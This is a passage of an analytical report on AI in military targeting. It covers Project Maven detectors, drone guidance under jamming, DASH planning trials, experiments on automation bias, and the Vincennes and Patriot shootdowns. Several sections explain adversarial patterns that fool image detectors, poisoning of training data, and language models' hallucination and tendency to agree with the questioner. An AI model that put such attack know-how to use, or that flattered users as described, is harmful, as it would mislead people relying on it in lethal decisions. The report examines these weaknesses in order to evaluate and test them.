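Detectors have trouble with good video too. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms in Somalia assessed each frame separately, so the box around an object flickered as the model found it in one frame and missed it in the next. They also flagged everything, and the analysts soon switched them off. Software can stop the flicker by showing a box only if the object appears in, say, 20 of the last 30 frames. This also removes brief false alarms, but a rock that looks like a building in every frame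 still gets a steady box, which looks more convincing than a flickering one.

Maven's staff also had to choose how to mark a person on the screen. A filled blob could hide an object on the person's shoulder, possibly a weapon, while a box left it visible. Choices like this, as well as the model itself, affected how well analysts could catch the model's mistakes.

### Decoys and doctored images

An inflatable launcher fools a detector that is working as designed, because the decoy looks like a launcher. A second kind of sensor may expose it, because rubber reflects radar differently from steel and a decoy has no warm engine. Whitworth said he always wants several overlapping sources for an identification. However, the enemy can put a heater and metal sheeting inside the decoy to fool both sensors at once.

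Attackers can also use patterns that would not fool any person. ARI cites a demonstration in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. Such tricks work because a detector adds up many small contributions. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a barely visible change to any one of them moves a raw score by 0.0002. Random changes to all 10,000 would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02. If an attacker picks the direction of every change, the score moves by 2. In the earlier example, that could lower the "launcher" score from 4 to 2 and raise the "truck" score from 1 to 3, which would change the label to "truck".

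An attacker needs access to the video feed to change every pixel. Someone with only paint and tape has a harder job, because the pattern has to keep working as the drone's distance and angle change. Knowing the recognition model helps a great deal. Road signs filmed from a car are much easier to attack this way than vehicles filmed from a moving drone, so the road-sign demonstration shows that the weakness exists but not how useful it would be in battle.

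ARI also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training images so that the model learns a wrong label. Ordinary tests may miss this, especially if the test images come from the same corrupted collection. Overnight retraining on newly gathered images, which helped so much in Ukraine, leaves little time to check where they came from.

### Jamming and onboard tracking

Satellite-navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. A drone that loses them can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but small errors build up. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five, because the position error grows with the square of time. The drone can correct this by matching its camera image to a stored map,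 but not where snow or shelling has changed the landmarks, or over open sea, where there are no landmarks.

Separately, a pilot who loses the radio link can no longer see through the drone's camera or steer it. The link tends to fail when the pilot most needs it, as the drone drops low behind hills or buildings and approaches a vehicle that may carry its own jammer. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but Manson points out that this would not work for a drone launched from a ship in the Pacific.

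Onboard terminal guidance is a cheaper option for the last stretch of flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, then software follows that patch of the image and steers towards it. Because a person has picked the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon. The software only has to track a target the pilot has already found, which is much easier than recognising a tank in an unknown scene. It can still lose the vehicle in smoke, or jump to a similar one that passes in front.

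The possible gain is large. Suppose a pilot hits the target half the time when the link holds, and jamming breaks the link on 60% of approaches. The hit rate is then 20%. If a tracker takes over before the link breaks and hits the target on 60% of approaches, the rate triples to 60%. These figures depend on what counts as an attempt. If a quarter of the drones never get near a target, the rates per drone launched are 15% and 45%. A developer who counts only the flights on which the tracker locked on would report a higher rate, and a hit on a decoy or a wreck might count as a success.

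When a drone keeps tracking a vehicle after losing its link, nobody can call the drone off if a family walks up. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but notes that there is no human fail-safe in that situation.

Letting the drone find its own target is the harder step, and Manson says automatic target recognition has not been successful on the US drones she investigated. Developers reworked Maven algorithms to run on board and fed them large amounts of data on Chinese ships. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and the developers showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. Late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone then held the effort back.

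Officials argued to Manson that software able to detect a ship but not identify it may be good enough at sea if civilian ships have had time to leave the area. This follows from the earlier arithmetic on rare targets, because nearly everything left would be hostile. The argument fails if a fishing boat stays behind or friendly ships enter, and it doesn't support using the same software over a town.

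### Language models and conflicting files

Suppose an analyst asks a language model about a house. The folder contains a 2023 record listing it as a militia office, a 2025 summary that repeats the record, and a drone video log from last week that shows children going in and out. The log is the newest source, and the summary is not independent evidence, but a model that counts documents will still favor the militia label two to one. A fluent paragraph describing the house as "a militia office with some civilian presence" would contain no invented facts and could still get a family killed.

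A useful test would therefore plant old, copied and contradictory reports in files with known answers. It would count made-up statements and also how often the model dropped a date, merged two places or left out a conflicting report. To check the ranking, testers could reorder the documents and see whether the priorities changed. They could also ask the question once neutrally and once as a request for evidence that the house is a militia office. Manson lists a tendency to agree with the questioner among the known weaknesses of these models, along with hallucination, the production of false statements that sound plausible.

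One safeguard she describes is to make the model check its answer before showing it. She told NPR (2026) that sources had assured her such methods can control errors rather well, and that she thought this needs continual testing. Self-checking may catch a sentence that has no basis in the folder, but it can't show that the 2023 record is out of date if the folder holds nothing newer.

Maven's language models also search the image detections for patterns, which adds another risk. If a detector mislabels the same rock as a building on every pass, the language model receives a month of consistent reports about a building. Its output could reasonably describe the site as permanent, and the analyst would read that as a finding from many observations. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA was running at least three tests of models that combine images with text, and that these models showed promise for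 faster and more complete identification. Whether they also reduce wrong identifications depends partly on whether someone traces each pattern back to the original images.

### From test scores to combat

The best evidence for machine vision in *Point, click, destroy* is a single case. Just before a US drone strike, a shepherd walked into view, and an analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. Maven's staff later ran the same video through the software, which detected him in less than a second. That difference could save a life, but the staff already knew there was a man in the video. The comparison also doesn't show how many false detections the software would have made in the same period, or whether the analyst would still have been paying attention to them.

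Staff in combat have to work out afterwards what they hit, without the correct answers that come with a test set, and often they cannot. An enemy who loses launchers will also hide the rest differently. Because the test images stay the same, a model can improve on the same benchmark every year while its results in the field get worse.

Image benchmark labels leave out most of what makes a strike right or wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On an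 image benchmark, this detection would count as a success whoever was in the vehicle. Such a benchmark would also fail to catch stale data. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises this problem because the school was once part of a naval compound, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

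## Experiments and exercises with people using machine advice

Recognition tests measure how software performs alone. To study how people use its output, researchers usually ask participants for an answer, show them advice and let them answer again. Because the researchers know the correct answers and randomly choose who gets bad advice, they can count cases of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. A headquarters usually can't count these cases from its own strike log.

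### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They started with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds and saw only part of each aircraft. In most of these rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong. The survey described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

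Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the adviser was an algorithm, the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that novices tend to distrust algorithms, people with a little knowledge rely on them too much, and experienced people are more balanced.

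That curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. Few participants knew much about AI (only 25 of 9,016 fully answered both quiz questions on it), so the 16% comes from the end of a fitted curve where there is little data. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible. People who had got every practice round right switched after an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got none right.

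In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets by email, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 completed surveys. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results cover only advice from an algorithm in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer.

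| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier trials with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are easy to misread because they are apparently shares of all trials, including the half or so in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve and civilians a little less than one time in five. Participants whose first answer was already wrong could not be misled either. If at least half of the first answers were right, wrong advice overturned between 8% and 17% of the cadets' right answers and between 18% and 36% of the civilians'.

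The last row of the table, which counts 229 rejections of good advice, shows even less. The advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, so this count would mean that they rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. Much more likely, it includes cadets who agreed with the advice from the start and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. They report that rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice, but because of how they counted rejections, this result is poor evidence that future officers ignore good software.

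The difference in automation bias is better established, though it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets. Its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps, but say they cannot prove it. Their model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, but not for country or year. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice may well depend on that knowledge, and chatbots became common in those three years.

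In the same model, which controlled for cadet status, neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The remaining explanations are other parts of military education, how West Point selects its students, and effort. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so many civilians may not have learned the task or may not have been trying.

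### Deciding whether to fire

People deferred much more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, eight grey pictures of possible drone destinations flashed past for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to launch a missile. The instructions warned that mistakes could kill children. The robot said when it introduced itself that it could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random.

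In the first experiment, 135 participants met a humanoid robot either in person or on a screen. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they reversed it 58.3% of the time. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online and reversed their identification after 67.3% of disagreements. After a disagreement, participants' decisions about the missile contradicted their first identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

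The robot's advice made participants considerably less accurate. In the first experiment, 72.1% of their initial identifications were correct, but only 53.8% of their final ones were correct when the robot had disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than tossing a coin. This can happen because people who are right about two-thirds of the time and then change most of their answers end up mostly wrong.

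Participants in the first experiment who switched to the robot's answer were not persuaded by it. Their average confidence was 49 out of 100 before the robot disagreed and 48 after they switched. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no indication that they were right.

Holbrook and colleagues also varied how human the robot seemed, but this made little difference. People changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its advice in a text box. Removing a friendly voice from a decision-support system would therefore probably do little to reduce how often people defer to it. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which would prevent some wrongful strikes if real operators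 behave the same way.

These reversal rates are well above the 18% to 36% estimated for civilians in the aircraft survey. One likely reason is that Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory, because the symbol had gone by the time they received the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could work out the answer from the picture. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people followed wrong advice less often when checking was easier. The drone and aircraft studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants in the drone task also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that the advice was random. Staff who skip the assessment after a strike also don't find out whether the advice they received was right.

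A third experiment concerned advice about values. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then chose whether to save more soldiers or more civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would cause about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million, with three compromises in between. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

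Of the 41 cadets advised by the robot, 20 changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human, which is nearly the same share. The West Point cadets also switched about equally often whether the advice came from algorithms or human analysts. People therefore defer to human advisers too, but a human adviser can't produce hundreds of proposals an hour. Every cadet in the study by Tossell and colleagues got the same two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group went without advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again.

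### Time pressure and stress

The aircraft survey contains some evidence on time pressure. In the harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after an algorithm's advice. Those rounds combined difficult pictures with time pressure and always came last, so the survey can't separate the effect of haste from those of poor visibility and tiredness. Some of the extra switching may also have been reasonable, because the harder pictures hid one identifying feature completely, and people who can't work out the answer have more reason to take advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also relied on AI advice more under time pressure, but they were not in physical danger.

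Holbrook and colleagues hypothesize that combat stress makes people trust machines more. They argue that people tend to attribute a mind to anything that seems to respond to them, and that resisting this tendency takes mental effort. They expect someone in danger to have less effort to spare and more need of a teammate. They say their own task was not particularly stressful, and participants could deliberate for as long as they liked.

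The opposite is also plausible, because a frightened person may cling to a first impression and reject anything that contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues mention an air defence crew that overrode a correct reading under extreme stress in 1988. An officer who already believes the house is a militia office might accept a wrong file without question and reject a correct warning about children. On average, people could then follow advice as often as before while making more of both kinds of error. An experiment on stress could detect this only if it recorded what people believed before the advice arrived, and counted separately how often they abandoned right answers and kept wrong ones.

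### Training and changes to the display

The West Point results are encouraging for training, but the participants were not randomly assigned to West Point. To test the academy's AI teaching, researchers could give it to half of a class in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and test everyone in between. If both halves followed wrong advice equally often, something other than the teaching would have to explain the difference from civilians. For now, the earlier review's finding that training did not prevent automation bias is still relevant, even though its evidence came from older kinds of automation.

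Procedures could require users to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a period of deliberation before the advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance among people planning healthy meals. But their own participants had already deliberated and recorded an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to the robot when its answer differed from theirs. Recording an answer first probably helps more if users must also name their evidence and can still see it on the screen when the advice arrives.

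In Maven, an analyst usually sees the yellow box before judging the image. That may influence people more than advice that comes after they have made up their minds, in which case these experiments understate the influence of machine advice. But a Maven analyst can also return to the image, look at other sources and ask a colleague, which participants in the drone task could not do.

Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the truck under the tarpaulin, the explanation "the shape and radio signals match a launcher" would add little if the user couldn't inspect either. A link to the radio intercept, with its time and the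 size of the area it could have come from, would let the user check the radio evidence.

The aircraft experiments also tested whether people respond to claims about an adviser's reliability. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, while the comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Preferring a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the result shows that cadets believed what they were told about the adviser. An officer with the same habit could rely too much on a model that passed its tests over desert and is now being used over snow.

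None of these studies gave participants a confidence score that varied from picture to picture, as Maven's does. If accurate, such a score could help people decide which pictures to check most carefully, but they would be less likely to catch errors if it were inflated.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue on philosophical grounds for training people rather than explaining how machines work. They argue that soldiers can responsibly use a system whose inner workings they don't understand if they have good judgement and character and know enough about what the system does. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon and stops the error from going further.

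The example depends on clear video and a reviewer with time to watch it. Wood and Rebera accept that a person in the decision process may be unable to intervene, for example because of automation bias. They also say that many of the qualities they want to train cannot be quantified. If so, an army would struggle to find out before a war whether the training had worked, although it could count how many planted errors its officers caught. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a finite resource. If they are right, a commander should limit how many proposals each officer decides on, however good the officer is.

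### Twenty people and the work of 2,000

Military exercises are more realistic than surveys because they use real staffs and larger systems. However, they often measure how much work gets done but not how often the machine's advice misleads people. One example is XVIII Airborne Corps' claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the performance to 2022 and trace the claim to a 2024 analysis by their own centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, so it doesn't come only from the software's seller.

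The claim has changed as people have repeated it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a hundredfold reduction in staff, while Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately. These are different achievements, because a cell with one-hundredth of the staff could take just as long over each target.

The two totals may not count the same kinds of worker either. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 in Iraq as support staff. Maven also needs support workers, including those who label its training images and the engineers who developed it with the corps' operators. A fair comparison would count them too, though their work serves many headquarters at once and the saving in staff would probably still be large.

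The kind of human work that disappeared also matters. Suppose that Drew Cukor's split of working time, 97% gathering data and 3% analysing it, applied to the 2003 cell, and that the smaller cell did the same work in the same time. For every 100 hours staff worked in 2003, they spent 3 on analysis. A hundredfold reduction leaves 1 hour for all tasks, so even if software did all the gathering, human analysis time would fall by two-thirds. Cukor's split may not fit that cell, and better displays may let people analyse faster. Still, a reduction this large could not have removed only data gathering unless analysis took up no more than 1% of the original work.

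### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared people with software more directly in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. In each trial, military operators and software developers work together for two weeks in Las Vegas on tools for one kind of decision. The first took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* reports that Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the laboratory, later said the average decision time in that trial had fallen sevenfold. The value of that gain is hard to judge without the error rates before and after.

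The second trial, in August 2025, compared how many options people and machines could produce. The machines made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The U.S. Department of War reported that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par" with humans.

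That is about 300 solutions per problem. If machine and human options are equally likely to be bad, a tool that produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones. The department mentions a case where 70% of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each option would need two and a half hours to review them all. Most staffs would read only the first few, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of options. The department added that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, but this seems to be an estimate.

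In the third trial, in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force software team supplied tools for drawing up courses of action, or plans for carrying out a task. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled navy ship. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

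Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To let companies take part without access to secrets, the trial used unclassified approximations of the systems and data that the operators knew. Participants received about 20 pages of documents beforehand and forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The 48% figure therefore comes from people working on an unfamiliar problem with unfamiliar data, and an experienced planning staff might do much better.

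The 97% came from a tool whose data had been unusually well prepared. Its developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted written descriptions into a form the software could use. In a campaign, someone would have to do that work again whenever new reports arrived, and some reports would be late or contradictory. Neither account describes anyone feeding the tools false or out-of-date information. Henley adds that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand.

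Choosing the best tool after seeing the results also overstates how well the machines performed. If seven tools each had an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and each made 20 plans, the highest score would average about 91% through luck alone. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average planning team, or test the winning tool again on new problems. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the percentages are based on, or whether the scorers knew which plans came from machines.

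Even so, the trial probably found a real advantage. Software doesn't lose details deep in a briefing, and generating a plan in less than a minute leaves time to check it. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, although Breaking Defense notes that planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force counts producing courses of action as only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

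The decision-support results don't include how well people did with the machine's plans in front of them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said that some of the output was about an "80% solution" and a good starting point. Planners who fix the other 20% could do better than a person or a machine alone, as Frost predicts human-machine teams will. But they might also stop checking because most plans are good, and let the bad ones through. With the best tool, about one plan in 33 was invalid, and the visual search experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing errors that rare. The comparison between 97% and 48% doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because it compares people with machines instead of testing them together.

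This trial deliberately put military personnel under stress. Ohlund gave them an hour for the problems so that they would feel pressed for time. But the reported scores are for plans people made without the software, so they don't show how people use its advice under stress. The accounts also mention no unstressed comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the 52% failure rate came from stress and how much from unfamiliar material.

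Later trials have added little public evidence on accuracy. Host (2026) reported in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force again observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in the follow-on MASH experiment. In the latest DASH event, a joint Air Force and Space Force crew tried new tools while researchers collected data on the crew's workload. Frost said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. To find out whether operators use that spare capacity to check the machine's recommendations, researchers would have to plant faulty ones and count how many the crew caught.

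Developers and operators work side by side at these events, so operators' complaints lead to immediate changes in the software. This helps improve the tool, but it makes the events a poor measure of how the tool will perform without its developers. A headquarters that has just moved and lost half its data links will not have a developer present to repair a spreadsheet.

### Conditions these studies did not test

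None of these studies put participants in physical danger, tested whether a tired crew relies on machine advice differently from a rested one, or measured what happens when a crew has spent hours approving good proposals before a bad one arrives. The survey experiments tested individuals, so they can't show whether a lawyer catches what an analyst missed, or trusts a file more because the analyst has already accepted it. Kahn and colleagues note that their design also could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no warning. Such failures are one of the two forms of automation bias, and may be the more dangerous form for someone defending a base against rockets.

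Armies could test several of these conditions without endangering anyone, on field exercises where they already keep soldiers awake. Organisers could insert known errors into the target queue in the second hour and again in the twentieth, cut some of the data feeds, and double the number of proposals for half the crews. They could compare how many wrong targets each crew approved and how many correct warnings it ignored. This would show the effects of fatigue and overload. Evidence on fear has to come from crews who fired in real operations, and from the investigators who later reconstructed what those crews saw on their screens, because participants in an exercise know that no one is going to die.

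## Accident investigations of air defence crews

The best evidence on how frightened crews use automation comes from air defence. Air defence crews have worked with automated systems under real attack since the 1980s. When they have shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators could sometimes compare the crew's memories with the computer's recording.

### Who fires in each mode

Air defence software keeps a "track", a running record of position, speed and height, for each object its radar follows. In manual mode, an operator picks a track and fires at it. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies the tracks, ranks them and prepares the shot, but a person must authorise it. In automatic mode, the software fires unless a person stops it.

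A ship can operate its weapons in different modes at the same time. When the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, one of its close-range guns was in automatic mode but under a "hold fire" order. To fire its missiles, a crew member had to press a "firing authorize" button and the captain had to turn a key, so people made the decision to fire them.

Crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, use "autonomous" in a different sense, to describe a battery working without its link to headquarters, whichever firing mode it is in.

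### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team reconstructed the engagement second by second from Aegis data tapes in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

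The airliner left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. When the airliner appeared on radar 47 nautical miles away, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

The crew also queried the plane's transponder through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, but both civil and military aircraft reply in Mode III. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, with the code the control tower had assigned. About three minutes after take-off, however, an operator saw a Mode II code on a separate display. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14.

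According to Fogarty, the operator selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the separate display kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas because someone had to move the query area by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. A military aircraft on the ground may have sent the reply, though the investigators could not verify this.

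| Time (GMT) | Distance | What the ship's data showed | What crew members reported or remembered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet, climbing, civil code | An F-14 |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing | An F-14; two later remembered a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet, climbing | Descending and speeding up |
| 06:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet, climbing | Mostly 6,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |

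The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude in real time. His crew could see it on their consoles, but a petty officer repeatedly reported over the internal voice network that the plane was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and knew to be reliable.

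The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision to fire, because the plane could have attacked from its true height. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The sequence of events gives Crist's view some support. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. By the time he fired, the plane was closer and he had heard that it was diving.

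The captain of the USS Vincennes had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision. In that time, one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought its pilot was probably too busy with take-off to monitor the distress frequency. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

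Two people came close to correcting the mistake. An officer on Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, operators thought the plane was a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. But he was not in the gun battle.

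The Pentagon's first public account repeated what the Vincennes crew had believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had initially described the aircraft as diving outside its air corridor, while Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, investigators would have had consistent but mistaken accounts from several crew members.

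### How stress may have affected the crew

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the crew's testimony differed from the data. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Once the petty officer believed that an F-14 was attacking, he may have heard and reported a dive because he expected an attacker to dive.

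It is plausible that stress distorted how the crew perceived the data, but the medical team arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and the Department of Defense report says only that stress "may have played a major role". The report also offers a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have called out the falling distance and others took it for altitude, or that he may have read the wrong line on his display. Noise and haste would make either mistake more likely, even if nobody's perception was distorted.

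Some of the distortion happened afterwards. An air controller remembered a real altitude but attached it to the wrong moment. He recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet at a distance of 6 miles, but according to the tapes, it was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

Holbrook and colleagues expected combat stress to make people trust machines more. On the USS Vincennes, the stressed crew trusted one another and neglected the machine's data. This single case doesn't refute the general hypothesis, but it shows that fear can also increase reliance on a confident colleague.

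The crew's organisation made this worse. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, leaving an inexperienced officer in that man's usual post. The petty officer saw the replacement as weak and took over the lead. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check on the air defence operators' reports. Rogers and his adviser were therefore relying on the same excited voice, so their agreement added little confirmation.

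### What Aegis had and had not identified

The investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' account that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was.

The system had the aircraft's correct altitude, speed and civil transponder code, but a person had to interpret them. The code alone could not establish that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had also used civil codes and at times followed civil air routes. A steady climb was stronger evidence against an attack but did not rule one out.

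Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the information in his computer system. Aegis had displayed numbers that key people did not check, so Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF query area follow the selected aircraft. Teaching crews to trust the system's output would be the remedy if Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew had refused to believe it.

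### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system's software had misclassified as missiles. On 22 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White in a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

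These labels mattered because of Patriot's orders. Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel's summary of the system's performance, says that Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned role against aircraft. If the jets had been labelled correctly, the crews' ordinary mission would have given them no reason to fire at either one.

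The Tornado's crew probably didn't know they were at risk. According to FlightGlobal, their IFF equipment had apparently lost power but seemed to them to be working. A later FlightGlobal article reported that the battery's operators were newly trained and that the battery was working autonomously because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf. The operators therefore had no easy way to ask whether a friendly jet was returning.

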